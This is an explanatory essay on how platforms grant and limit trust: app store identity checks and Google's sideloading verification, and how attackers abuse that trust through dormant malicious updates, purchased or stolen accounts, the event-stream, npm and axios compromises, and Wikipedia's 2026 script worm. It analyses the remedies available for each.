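Apple and Google Play both ask developers for a legal identity, and organisations must also supply a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier from Dun & Bradstreet. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google Play charges $25 once. These fees are trivial for someone planning to steal from bank accounts, but they can matter to a student in a poor country, which was Friedman and Resnick's objection to charging for names.

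Apple lets a new developer submit an app for review without a test period. Google requires the two-week test with 12 testers described in the first section, but only for personal accounts created after 13 November 2023.

Developers who don't know 12 willing people can trade testing with strangers. AppSwap's *Google Play Closed Testing Requirements* advertises an exchange in which a developer gets one tester for each app they test, and promises 12 testers within a few days. The testers may be real people rather than the fake identities of a Sybil attack, but they joined to get their own apps published. Even conscientious testers would find nothing wrong with an app that was harmless during the test.

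There are no further formal levels after this, but a developer's power keeps growing with each download, and no one has to promote them for this to happen. Phones usually install updates automatically, so a developer with 50,000 users can put new code on 50,000 phones.

### Apps that turn harmful after approval

An attacker can abuse the trust an app gains as its audience grows. The attacker first publishes a useful, harmless app, which passes review. Downloads and good ratings attract more users. Once the audience is large enough, the attacker releases an update that contains harmful code or fetches it from a server.

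In July 2025 the security company ThreatFabric described an Android app that followed this pattern. "Document Viewer – File Reader" appeared on Google Play in May 2025 and worked as a document reader for about six weeks. It gained more than 50,000 downloads and ranked among the most popular free tools in the United States. An update then added code that downloaded Anatsa, a program for stealing from bank accounts, as a separate app. Anatsa could cover a victim's banking app with a false maintenance notice, which made the victim less likely to see the theft or call the bank.

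ThreatFabric found that the harmful version spread from 24 to 30 June, and Google removed the app. A week is short compared with the xz case, but long enough for attackers to steal from users. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, since some users had probably deleted the app or not yet updated it.

An app that fetches code from a server is much harder to review. The reviewer sees only what the server sends during the review, and the attacker can send something harmless until the update is approved. Google Play forbids apps from downloading executable code from outside the store, but the rule can be enforced only if someone notices the download.

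Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, have the same weakness. In December 2025 Koi Security, a company that analyses such software, described a group of five extensions with about 300,000 installs in total. The best known, Clean Master, had been available since 2018 or 2019, and Google's extension store had given it badges marking it as trustworthy. In mid-2024 its publisher released an update that made each browser check a server every hour and run whatever code it received. The publisher could then change the attack without submitting another update.

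Koi Security published its findings about a year and a half after that update. The extensions had behaved well for around five years, longer than the longest probation in the earlier table of attackers' costs. Koi Security thinks the publisher planned this from the start, although a publisher who became dishonest only in 2024 would have much the same record. In either case, the extensions had earned their old ratings and badges with versions that users were no longer running.

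A store could limit the damage by sending each update to a few users first. Google Play already lets developers do this. If it required them to start with 1% of users, a harmful update to an app with 50,000 users would initially reach about 500. But an attacker could keep the update harmless until everyone had it, then activate the harmful behavior from a server. Stores therefore also need to monitor apps after installation, as Google does by scanning the apps on Android phones with Play Protect.

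### Facebook, Google and the certificates for employees' apps

Apple also lets companies distribute iPhone apps without App Store review. Companies often write apps for their own staff, such as a shuttle timetable or an unfinished version of a product. Under its enterprise programme, which costs $299 a year, Apple gives a company a certificate to sign these apps. An iPhone will run a signed app once the phone's owner agrees to trust the company. Apple's agreement allows only employees to use the apps, but in 2019 the certificates also worked on other people's phones.

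In January 2019 the news site TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used its certificate to distribute a market-research app to the public. Facebook paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install it. The app routed their internet traffic through Facebook and asked for enough access to let Facebook see much of what they did online. Apple had forced Facebook to withdraw a similar data-collecting app from the App Store in August 2018.

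Apple revoked Facebook's certificate the day after the report. This disabled both the research app on iPhones and Facebook's internal apps, because the same certificate covered them all. Employees lost their test versions of Facebook and Instagram along with apps for everyday tasks. TechCrunch then found that Google had distributed a research app called Screenwise Meter in the same way. Google apologised and withdrew it, but Apple revoked Google's certificate too. Apple restored both companies' access within about a day.

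Apple knew who both companies were, and both had a great deal to lose. But Apple had no way to see how they used the certificates, so journalists discovered the misuse. Smaller companies had also been misusing them. In February TechCrunch found a dozen pornography apps and a dozen gambling apps that reached the public through enterprise certificates.

Revocation worked quickly because Apple could disable every copy at once, which the xz project could not do with its releases. But a penalty that stops a large company's internal software is hard to keep in place. Separate certificates for separate purposes would have let Apple disable only the research apps. A technical limit on which phones could run the apps would have made the misuse harder.

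### Google's identity checks outside its own store

Android has long let people install apps from other stores or directly from a website, which is called sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers who distribute apps this way would also have to verify their identity. They must register each app, which links its unique identifier to their account. The rule applies to certified Android devices, which include Google's services and make up most Android phones outside China.

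Google opened verification to all developers in March 2026. Under the original timetable on the Android Developers Blog, the requirement would have covered every app installed on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from that September. But even in those four countries, the rule that took effect on 30 September initially covers only apps from seven stores, as Google (2026) explained in June. The stores are Google Play and those run by Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion.

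The seven-store check will start expanding to the rest of the world in January 2027, and Google plans to extend it to every source of apps over the following months (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

| Route | What the developer needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Full account | $25 and verified identity | No cap on the number of devices |
| Limited distribution account | No fee or government ID | 50 authorised devices |
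| "Advanced flow" | No verification | Each user must change a setting and wait 24 hours |
| Android Debug Bridge, a developers' tool | No verification | The user must install apps with a technical tool |
| Company store on managed devices | No verification | The company's IT administrator chooses the apps |

*Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google raised the cap for students and hobbyists from the original 20 devices to 50. The company-store exemption resembles Apple's enterprise programme, but it applies only to devices that the company manages. So a member of the public who wanted $20 a month would have to let the company manage their phone as well as install an app.

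By November 2026 millions of apps were registered, and Google says they account for over 99% of Android installs. This suggests most people will notice little change. But popular apps dominate any count of installs, and Google registered many Google Play apps automatically. The figure therefore doesn't show how many small developers have refused to register or haven't heard of the rule.

### Google's case for verification

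Google wants to stop scammers from replacing a banned app with another under a new name. Its *Frequently asked questions* describes criminals who pressure people into installing apps that steal personal information and drain bank accounts. If each app is tied to a real identity, a ban should be harder to evade. Friedman and Resnick's remedy for easily replaced pseudonyms also relied on an intermediary that knew each applicant's real name. But their carbon-paper envelope kept the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belonged to whom, whereas Google can link each developer's name to their apps.

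When Google announced the rule, it reported finding over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources on the internet than on Google Play. This difference is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it doesn't show how much identity checks would help, because Google Play also reviews its apps. Verification outside the store collects no information about what an app contains or does, so a verified developer could still distribute something like the document reader. An attacker could also buy an account that somebody else had verified.

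To guard against scams, the advanced flow requires a user who wants an unregistered app to turn on a developer setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait a day. Restarting ends any call or remote connection that a scammer might be using to give instructions, and the wait gives the victim time to ask someone for advice. Users have to do this only once, because the choice carries over to new phones on the same account.

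Unlike probation, this control delays the potential victim and requires nothing of the developer. It should work best against scams that depend on panic. A fraudster who has spent weeks gaining someone's confidence could call again the next day.

### Objections from F-Droid and independent developers

F-Droid is a non-profit store that distributes only free, open-source Android apps and checks them for advertisements and trackers. Volunteers wrote many of these apps, and some of them have no connection with Google. In September 2025, F-Droid objected that it could not force these developers to register with Google. It said it could not register the apps itself either, because claiming their identifiers would "effectively seize exclusive distribution rights". It warned that the registration rule would end the project in its present form.

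The warning came before Google offered the advanced flow. In *Let's talk security*, published the same month as the warning, Google promised that sideloading was "not going away", but the exceptions it described were for developers' tools, managed devices and small groups of users. Google has since published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores. It may also let a second developer register an identifier already in use, after an extra review, which partly answers the objection about exclusive rights.

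F-Droid was still operating in September 2026 and preparing a major update, according to *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026). Google's rule has not reached F-Droid yet, so this does not refute F-Droid's warning. When it does, committed users can complete the advanced flow once and carry on, but people trying F-Droid for the first time may give up when they have to wait until the next day.

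Phones will refuse updates to unregistered apps unless the user has enabled the advanced flow or uses the developers' tool. Existing users who never learn about the setting could therefore keep an old version with a known security flaw, even though the measure is meant to improve security. This would affect only a small share of installs.

In February 2026, about 40 organisations signed an open letter against the rule. Nextcloud (2026), a signatory that makes file-sharing software, reproduces it in full. Many of the signatories' objections concern Google's power rather than the inconvenience. A developer whom Google bans from its store can currently still offer an app elsewhere. Under the new rule, losing a verified account could cut the developer off from most Android users everywhere, so a mistaken ban would do far more damage. The signatories also warn that a central register could expose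 people who write politically sensitive software to government requests for their names.

Google replies that developers who want to remain anonymous can use a limited account, which is capped at 50 devices, or reach people who have enabled the advanced flow. Fifty devices are probably enough for a student sharing a game with friends, but they are too few for someone distributing a tool to evade censorship. To use the advanced flow, frightened or inexperienced users have to dismiss a security warning. The rule exempts devices in countries under sanctions, but many other governments also punish developers who distribute censorship-evasion tools.

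The signatories also suspect a commercial motive. EFF, an American digital-rights group, points out that Google announced the rule while fighting a court order that would stop it from punishing developers who use competing stores. Registration could show Google which apps its rivals distribute and who makes them. The developers of LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, are more cautious. *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes their argument that fraud can be a real problem even if the solution conveniently gives Google more control.

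A weaker argument in the letter is that existing protections are sufficient because Google has shown no evidence otherwise. People do lose money to sideloaded malware. A more precise objection is that Google could have introduced the 24-hour wait for apps from unknown sources without collecting developers' identities. Google could have tested the two measures separately in the first four countries, but it introduced them within about two months of each other, so any fall in fraud will be hard to attribute to either.

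### What the stores' annual totals leave out

Google publishes yearly totals of the apps it kept off Google Play for breaking its rules and the developer accounts it banned.

| Year | Apps blocked from Google Play | Developer accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | More than 80,000 |

Google attributes the recent decline partly to identity checks and testing requirements, which it believes discourage bad developers from trying. That may be right, but the totals would also fall if attackers had become better at passing review or if each banned person had held fewer accounts. Google could also have presented a rise in the totals as a success, because it would have caught more.

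Apple reported a similar amount of activity for 2024. It rejected about 1.9 million of 7.7 million submissions, closed about 146,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud and refused another 139,000 applications for new accounts. Most of the rejected submissions were not attacks. Apple also rejects apps that crash or have misleading descriptions, and it later approved about 295,000 of the rejected submissions after developers fixed them. One app can be rejected several times, so Apple's count of submissions is not comparable with Google's count of apps.

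Neither company's totals show how much abuse it missed. If the 1.75 million apps that Google Play blocked in 2025 were 99% of those that broke its rules, about 18,000 got through. If they were 90%, about 194,000 did. A fake torch app with ten users also adds as much to the total as a banking trojan with 50,000.

Outside researchers can estimate how many unwanted apps got through by examining phones instead of the store's own records. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021) used security software records from 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019. Unwanted apps included malware and aggressive advertising. They made up about 0.6% of the apps installed through Google Play, compared with 3.2% of those from other stores.

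Google Play was therefore about five times safer per app by this measure, which is good evidence that its controls have some effect. The gap is much smaller than Google's 50-fold figure, but the two are not directly comparable. Google counted only malware and compared its store with downloads from the internet. People got 87% of their apps from Google Play, so it was still the source of 67% of the unwanted ones. Checking the identities of developers outside the store would not have affected those apps.

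## Permissions that are sold, handed over or stolen

A person or a team earns trust, but platforms attach it to something that can change hands, such as an account, a cryptographic key or the name of a product. When someone new takes control of an account, its age, record and permissions stay the same. An attacker can therefore buy a permission, persuade its owner to hand it over, or steal it, instead of spending years earning trust as Jia Tan did in the xz project.

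Buying an account removes most of the costs in the attacker's condition, because the buyer has no probation to complete and doesn't risk being refused promotion. If an account costs P, abuse is profitable when (1−p)·G > P, where p is still the chance that someone stops the abuse and G is the gain if it succeeds. With p at 50%, a $200 account is worth buying for any gain above $400. In the earlier example, an attacker who spent two years earning the same kind of access needed a gain of about $546,000.

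### Why dishonest buyers want a good name

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its reputation. Customers cannot see when a name changes owner, so names keep their value and firms trade them. He showed that the market has no stable outcome in which only good firms buy good names.

*Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) explains why bad newcomers have more reason than good ones to buy a reputation. Good newcomers can build one by doing good work, so buying one only saves them time, while bad newcomers can't build one at all.

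Their own model concerns sales that customers can see, such as when a retiring doctor in Germany sells a practice. Patients learn at their first treatment how good the new doctor is. A bad doctor soon loses many of the most profitable patients, while a good one keeps them and can therefore afford to bid more for the practice. Good owners still sell their reputations, but to other good owners.

This result suggests that platforms should announce changes of ownership, but it assumes that bad buyers need customers to stay. A thief who buys a browser extension may need only one update to steal from its users. Suppose an honest buyer expects to earn $100 a month from the extension for two years, or $2,400, and a thief expects to steal $5,000 in a week. The thief can outbid the honest buyer even if every user leaves afterwards.

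### What accounts cost

Kaspersky's *Overview of Google Play threats sold on the dark web* covers offers posted on nine underground forums between 2019 and 2023. Google Play developer accounts sold for about $200, and sometimes for as little as $60. Criminals had hacked the accounts or registered them, sometimes with stolen identities. The price depended on features such as the number of apps an account had published and how often people had downloaded them, so buyers were paying for the account's track record. The account was a small part of an attacker's budget, since a tool for slipping harmful code into a Google Play app cost $6,975 on average.

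Most of these offers predate Google's testing requirement for new personal accounts. Older accounts are exempt, which has presumably made them more valuable to buyers.

Sellers charge more for older accounts. One website in DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of shops that sell accounts openly, listed a new Twitter account at $9 and an old one at $20. Other shops offered accounts that had supposedly passed identity checks, and one sold accounts for AI services, including ChatGPT and Grok. These are advertised prices, and some sellers may never deliver.

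The trade in social media accounts is better documented. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 accounts on 11 marketplaces in five months, with a median price of $157. Their total value was over $64 million, an average of about $1,700, so a minority of expensive accounts must make up most of the total. According to *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of repurposed YouTube accounts, the largest such marketplace holds payments in escrow, settles disputes and checks that sellers control the accounts they sell. The buyer of a YouTube channel can change its public name but not its permanent ID.

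Old accounts are useful to attackers because they look ordinary. Datadog Security Labs' *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (July 2026) described campaigns that mapped companies' code and staff on GitHub, often through dormant accounts several years old. Datadog doesn't establish whether the attackers bought these accounts or had registered them long before. GitHub also recently exempted older accounts from projects' limits on outsiders, which gives attackers another reason to want them.

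### A browser extension under new management

John Tuckner, who runs a company that checks browser extensions, tested how easily one could change owners. CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises* reports that he bought an extension called Website Blocker for $50 and paid $5 to transfer it in Google's extension store. Hours after submitting an update, he could send new code to its users. The update harmlessly redirected one web address to a pop video. Browsers installed it silently because they ask users for approval only when an update needs new permissions.

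QuickLens, an extension for searching the screen with Google's image search, went through the same process with a worse outcome. Its developer offered it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. The owner listed in the store changed on 1 February 2026, and a harmful update followed 16 days later. About 7,000 people used the extension, according to The Hacker News (2026). The updated extension still worked normally, but it also disabled security protections on the web pages people visited and checked a server every five minutes for code to run.

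Researchers believe the same attacker acquired a second extension from the same developer. It had about 800 users and a "Featured" badge that Google had given it before the sale. Its new version showed a fake browser update that installed a password-stealing program. The developer may have made QuickLens to sell it, but that is not evidence that the developer knew what the buyer intended.

Other sales lead to changes that are merely annoying. Risky Plugins' *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change* describes an extension with about 500,000 installs whose new owner added a pop-up banner. According to the review, the owner also acquired broad access to the pages people visit and could use it in a later release.

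### How a stranger was given event-stream

Owners also give permissions away, often because they want help. In 2018 the programmer Dominic Tarr was still responsible for event-stream, a small JavaScript package on npm, the main public registry for such packages. He had not used it for years, but more than 1,500 other packages relied on it. A stranger called right9ctrl emailed to ask if they could maintain it. "I gave it to him", Tarr wrote in a comment reproduced in *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018).

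*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what happened next. Tarr had given right9ctrl full publishing rights by early September, before right9ctrl had built any record in the project. right9ctrl then made a few harmless improvements. On 9 September, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, so anyone who installed event-stream would automatically get flatmap-stream too. A version of flatmap-stream released on 5 October contained malicious code.

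This made the attack hard to see. Nothing in event-stream's own code was harmful, and right9ctrl removed the dependency from the newest version while many projects continued to use the older one. The malicious code also did nothing outside Copay, an app for storing Bitcoin. Inside Copay, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole the keys needed to spend the money. Copay's developers first denied releasing the malicious code, but npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that they later confirmed they had unknowingly included it in several releases.

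As with xz, a side effect exposed the attack. The malicious code used an outdated function, which triggered a warning in an unrelated program. A developer reported the warning on 29 October, and another user traced it to event-stream on 20 November. npm removed the code on 26 November, 52 days after its release. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* put downloads at 8 million in two and a half months, but that period began almost a month before the harmful version existed, and only Copay users were at risk. Arvanitis and colleagues report that the attack directly affected several Copay users.

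Many programmers blamed Tarr. He replied in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that sharing publishing rights had long been common practice, and that he had believed the offer of help was sincere. He argued that a maintainer cannot sell or rent a free package but remains responsible for it. He wanted the companies and programmers who relied on such packages to either pay for maintenance or take part in it. This is a fair account of his incentives, but it doesn't explain why a stranger needed publishing rights immediately. Tarr could have kept those rights and reviewed right9ctrl's work before each release, but that would have taken time he no longer wanted to spend on the package.

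### Stolen accounts on npm and Wikipedia

On 8 September 2025 attackers took over the npm account of Josh Junon, a maintainer of several popular packages. They had sent him an email that appeared to come from npm and asked him to update his two-factor authentication. According to the text reproduced by fasterthanli.me, accounts without the update would be locked from 10 September. Junon followed the link to a fake site. According to the security company Upwind, the attackers collected his password and a one-time login code there and used the code before it expired.

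The attackers published harmful versions of 18 packages, which stayed available for about two hours, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk*. A University of Calgary page puts the packages' combined downloads at over 2.6 billion a week. That is about 31 million every two hours, but many projects specify an older version and would not have received the harmful one. The attackers earned very little. Decipher (2025) reported that the wallets linked to the campaign held about $600.

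The attack on axios, a package that programs use to request data over the internet, took more preparation. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes a post-mortem by its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, describing how he was deceived. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a chat workspace with the company's branding and what looked like profiles of its staff. He then joined a video meeting with what seemed to be several of them. A message said that something on his computer was out of date, and the update he installed gave the attackers remote control of it. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the operation to a North Korean group.

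At 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, the attackers published the first of two harmful versions. The first confirmed infection came 89 seconds later, according to SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack*. Users posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) reports that another maintainer noticed but could not revoke the stolen account's access and had to contact npm. At 03:15, just under three hours after the first version appeared, npm removed both.

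It is unclear how many computers the attackers reached. Published figures for axios range from over 40 million to over 300 million downloads a week, or between about 700,000 and 5 million in an average period of that length. Many of those would have been of older, safe versions. At the $5,000 a month assumed for the patient attacker in the earlier table, two weeks of work would cost the attackers about $2,500 per person, compared with $107,000 for two years.

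Attackers have stolen Wikipedia administrators' accounts too. In late November 2018 one attacker took over several accounts, including those of at least four administrators, and used them to vandalise the site. Wikipedia's newsletter for administrators then warned them not to reuse passwords from other websites, since a breach elsewhere could expose those passwords. The administrators' years of good work did not protect the site once someone else had their passwords. Other editors could at least reverse the vandalism.

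### Which remedies stop which route

Most of the available remedies protect against either theft or a change of owner.

| Remedy | Sale or voluntary handover | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | No protection, because the owner cooperates | Stops fake login pages, but not an attacker who controls the owner's computer |
| Short-lived credentials | No protection | Limits how long a stolen credential works |
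| Publishing only through a known build system | Little protection, because the new owner controls the system | Stops direct uploads and leaves more traces in public code |
| Notice to users of a new owner | Helps if the transfer is declared | Little protection |
| Fresh probation after a transfer | Helps if the transfer is declared and the attacker is impatient | No protection |

Phishing-resistant login usually relies on a physical key or a passkey stored on a device. The device checks the website's address before responding, so a fake site gets nothing it can use on the real one. This would probably have protected Junon's account, because the attackers needed him to type a code into the wrong page. It would have given Saayman less protection, because malware can often act through logged-in sessions.

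OpenAI has required this protection since 1 June 2026 for individuals who use its most permissive cybersecurity models through its trusted access programme. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system has it, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The protection makes accounts harder to steal, but a vetted user could still share one.

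Short-lived credentials work best against thieves who collect passwords or access tokens and use them weeks later. The axios attackers needed less than three hours, so a token that expired after a day would not have stopped them. An attacker who still controls the owner's computer can also wait for the owner to obtain a new token.

Some projects publish through a build system that creates each release from the public code and signs it. Axios already had one. But npm still accepted direct uploads, so the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload their versions without going through the build system, according to Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026). If the project had turned off direct uploads, the attackers would have had to change the public code or the build instructions first. Their control of Saayman's GitHub account might have let them do so, but other maintainers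 would have had a better chance of noticing.

The main problem with a sale is that users don't know about it. Chrome doesn't notify users when an extension changes owner, although Make Tech Easier recommends an extension that watches for changes to the developer's name, email address or website. That extension would have flagged QuickLens about two weeks before the harmful update. But a seller can hand over the login and leave the public details unchanged. Kaspersky found a buyer asking for a Google Play account together with access to the developer's email, which would make that easier. If stores warned users about every declared sale, more sellers might hide theirs.

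A store could put a new owner on probation, much like a newcomer, by reviewing their first updates more closely or sending them to a small share of users for the first month. The harmful QuickLens update came well within a month of the change in ownership, and flatmap-stream turned malicious about a month after Tarr gave up control of event-stream. Both attackers could have waited longer, as the Wikipedia administrator Wifione did for eight months. Probation would also delay honest people who take over abandoned software and may need to fix a security flaw quickly.

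A stricter alternative is to keep the old name with the old owner and make the successor publish under a new one. Users then have to decide whether to trust the newcomer. But many would never switch, and would keep running software that nobody maintains.

Users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions. A one-day delay would have protected them in both npm account thefts, because npm removed the harmful releases within hours. It would not have helped against event-stream, where the malicious code was available for more than seven weeks. Waiting also postpones urgent security fixes, and if everyone waited, fewer people would run new versions early enough to notice problems.

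## Permissions that carry too much power

An account thief, a sockpuppet and an honest volunteer who makes a mistake can each do only what the account's permissions allow. No platform can keep all of them out, so the harm they do depends on what each permission allows as well as on who holds it.

### Three measures of a permission's power

A permission's power depends on how many people one action reaches, whether anyone reviews the action first, and how fast others can undo it. A newcomer's edit to a Wikipedia article usually takes effect without review, but it reaches only that article's readers, and any of them can reverse it. When Jia Tan published the first backdoored version of xz, nobody else had to approve it. The release could have reached a large share of the world's servers, and the project had no way to remove it from them.

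A strong safeguard on one measure can make up for a weakness on another. Wikipedia can let strangers edit without review because edits are easy to reverse. Google Play reviews app updates before release because they reach every user of the app, and withdrawing the app cannot reverse a theft from a bank account.

### How Wikipedia divided administrators' powers

Wikipedia editors can now separately get several powers that only administrators used to hold. One is rollback, which undoes all of an editor's latest consecutive changes to a page with a single click. Editors without it can do the same thing more slowly, and anyone can reverse a mistaken rollback, so there was little reason to reserve it for administrators.

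Heavily used templates on Wikipedia are pieces of text or code that many pages share. A change to one appears on every page that uses it, so these templates need protection. The people who maintain them need technical skill but not the power to block users. In line with the principle of least privilege, a separate template editor permission lets them do this work without going through a request for adminship.

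In 2018, Wikipedia took away most administrators' power to edit site-wide code, the pages of JavaScript on each wiki that run automatically in every visitor's browser. Until then, any administrator could change these pages. An attacker who took over one administrator's account could therefore run code in every visitor's browser, according to a proposal that year on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers and volunteers track technical work.

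Most administrators could not write JavaScript, so they had little use for the power. Those with few computer skills were a particular risk because they often had weaker passwords and outdated systems. The power came bundled with many others, so communities rarely considered it when choosing administrators or worried about inactive ones who still had it.

The developers moved the power to a new group, interface administrators, which few people needed to join. In a discussion of the new role, an editor on Wikipedia (2018) counted 485 changes of this kind by 27 people in the previous year. By March 2026 the English Wikipedia had only 15 interface administrators, according to The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026), and they had to use two-factor authentication.

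Suppose each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being taken over by an attacker. If all 861 administrators could edit site-wide code, an attacker would gain that power about once every 14 months on average. If only 15 accounts could, it would happen about once every 67 years. The real improvement is probably smaller, because attackers would concentrate on those 15. Restricting the permission to fewer accounts also doesn't limit the damage that any one of them can do.

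### The incident of 5 March 2026

Many Wikipedia editors use scripts written by other volunteers, for instance to add buttons to the editing page. On 5 March 2026, Wikimedia Foundation staff were reviewing the security of such scripts when they "inadvertently activated dormant code" that was malicious. According to the Foundation's statement, reproduced in *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026), the code was active for 23 minutes and deleted pages on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers coordinate Wikimedia's projects.

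In Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only*, volunteers pieced together the rest from public records. In 2023, vandals used a script to attack two other Russian-language wikis. The following year, a user of the Russian Wikipedia saved the script on a personal page, where it sat unused. Then, as a test, a Foundation employee loaded hundreds of other people's scripts into his own account on Meta-Wiki, including this one.

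A script has the permissions of whoever runs it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026), the employee's account belonged to a staff group with extensive permissions across all of Wikimedia's sites. The script could therefore add itself to Meta-Wiki's site-wide code and run in other visitors' browsers. When someone removed it, it used other privileged visitors' accounts to restore itself without their knowledge. The Signpost cites an estimate by the news site Bleeping Computer that the script changed about 3,996 pages and replaced the personal script pages of 85 accounts.

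Engineers made every Wikimedia wiki read-only to stop the spread. Users reported that they could not edit from 15:32 UTC, and Pingoru's copy of the official status page, *Wikis were in read only mode* (2026), shows editing restored by 17:09. Wikimedia's weekly technical news (2026) gave the read-only time as two hours. Personal scripts stayed off longer. The Foundation restored the deleted pages and had no reason to believe that personal information had leaked.

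The outcome depended partly on luck. JPxG, who investigated the incident for The Signpost, compared the script to "a random grenade that was left lying in a cornfield". The script was supposed to fetch more code from an outside address, and that code could have been anything, but the address no longer existed.

Nobody involved had been wrongly promoted, so a longer probation, a stricter vote or a better identity check would have made no difference. The employee was a real member of staff using the access that came with his job. The privileged visitors whose accounts restored the code had done nothing to show that they were unfit for their roles. The person who saved the script needed no special permission, since any registered user can create a personal script page. That person probably did not know the script was running.

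The permission itself was weak on all three measures. One change reached everyone who visited the wiki, nobody had to review it, and other people's accounts undid the repairs.

### What the Foundation changed

The Foundation made two immediate changes, which one of its managers described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *CSP blocks access to publicai-proxy.alaexis.workers.dev; breaks citation verification userscript* (2026). Anyone who wants to change site-wide code must now log in again first. Browsers also now block scripts on Wikimedia's sites from contacting outside addresses that are not on an approved list, whereas previously scripts could contact any address. The manager expected to adjust both measures but not to return to what he called "a very high-risk state".

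The extra login would not have stopped the employee from running the script. According to a developer in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Editing sitewide JS/CSS pages should require elevated security*, its main benefit would have been to prevent other visitors' accounts from automatically restoring the harmful code. The first person to notice the code could then have removed it for good, and the wikis could have stayed open.

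The list of approved addresses has an obvious gap, because it includes services where anyone can publish code. One volunteer took less than 15 minutes to open new accounts, publish a harmless script on such a service and show how a wiki page could load it. The Foundation's manager replied that these services will eventually come off the list, which still reduces the risk because attackers can no longer use addresses they fully control.

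The list also broke legitimate tools, including one that helps editors check whether a source supports a claim. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *CSP adjustments related to the 2026 user javascript incident*, a staff member apologised for introducing the list without the notice the Foundation had planned to give. The Foundation has since approved most of the addresses volunteers requested.

### Ways to limit a permission

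The Foundation chose from a wider set of possible limits. The table shows how each affects the three measures.

| Limit | Reach of one action | Review beforehand | Speed of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions | Unchanged, but fewer accounts can take the action | None added | May be slower, because fewer people can make repairs |
| Second approver | Unchanged once approved | Required | Slower if repairs also need approval |
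| Rights that expire or that users switch on for a task | Unchanged while the right is active | None added | Faster if idle accounts can no longer restore the damage |
| Delayed release | Unchanged after the delay | Possible, if someone looks | Easy until the delay ends |
| Staged release | Small at first | Early users act as testers | Easier in the early stages |
| Rate limit | Unchanged | None added | Faster, because there is less to undo |

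### A second approver

In April 2026 a volunteer proposed requiring two people to approve any change to site-wide code. Supporters argued in Wikimedia Phabricator's *For very high-risk actions, require approvals from 2 distinct people* (2026) that this would guard against stolen accounts and mistakes. The rule would also need a way to check that one person did not control both approving accounts, which is the Sybil problem again.

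Opponents replied that small wikis may have nobody qualified to check the code, and that a second interface administrator might understand it no better than the first. Editors on larger wikis already discuss many changes before making them. Another participant doubted that the rule would have prevented the March incident, because the employee could easily have found a colleague to approve his test. The Foundation preferred to work on the extra login, and the proposal was closed.

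A second person's approval could still have helped, even though a colleague might well have approved the test, because the script then changed the site-wide code by itself, which nobody had intended. If that change had needed separate approval, the second person would have seen an unexplained edit to one of the wiki's most sensitive pages.

A good reviewer could do more than years of probation to deter deliberate attackers. A reviewer who caught 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would raise the chance of stopping the abuse from 50% to 90%. In the earlier example, that increase deterred more attackers than extending probation from two years to four.

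It is uncertain whether real reviewers do that well. Linux developers accepted none of the University of Minnesota's flawed patches, but there were few of them and they came from strangers. People probably look less closely at a change from a colleague they have trusted for years. Reviewers also cannot catch changes they never see, such as the altered file in the xz release package.

Reviewers may also lose concentration because harmful changes are rare. If one in 1,000 changes to site-wide code were harmful, a reviewer would see one about every two years at a rate of 485 changes a year. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless changes in a row may easily approve the next one without reading it.

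Employees of Fandom, a company that hosts wikis for fans of games and television, approve all site-wide code before it goes live, according to a participant in the Phabricator discussion of the extra login. This avoids relying on volunteers who know one another, but the company has to pay for the work, and communities lose some control over their own sites.

### Rights that are active only when needed

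An interface administrator's permission normally applies to everything they do while logged in. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Editing user JS/CSS pages of another user should require elevated security*, one administrator estimated that he needed the permission less than 1% of the time, while every script he used had it all the time. He would have been happy to switch it on only for particular tasks.

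If he did, a harmful script that ran once at a random moment would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of running while the permission was active. But a script that kept running could wait until he switched it on. Some volunteers therefore suggest an editing page where user-written scripts can't run, or a separate account that never loads them. Either would protect the permission while it is in use, although the code is harder to test on a page without scripts.

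Giving rights a fixed expiry date addresses a different problem, by removing permissions from people who have become inactive and might not notice if someone took over their accounts. It would not have helped in March 2026, when an active employee set off the script.

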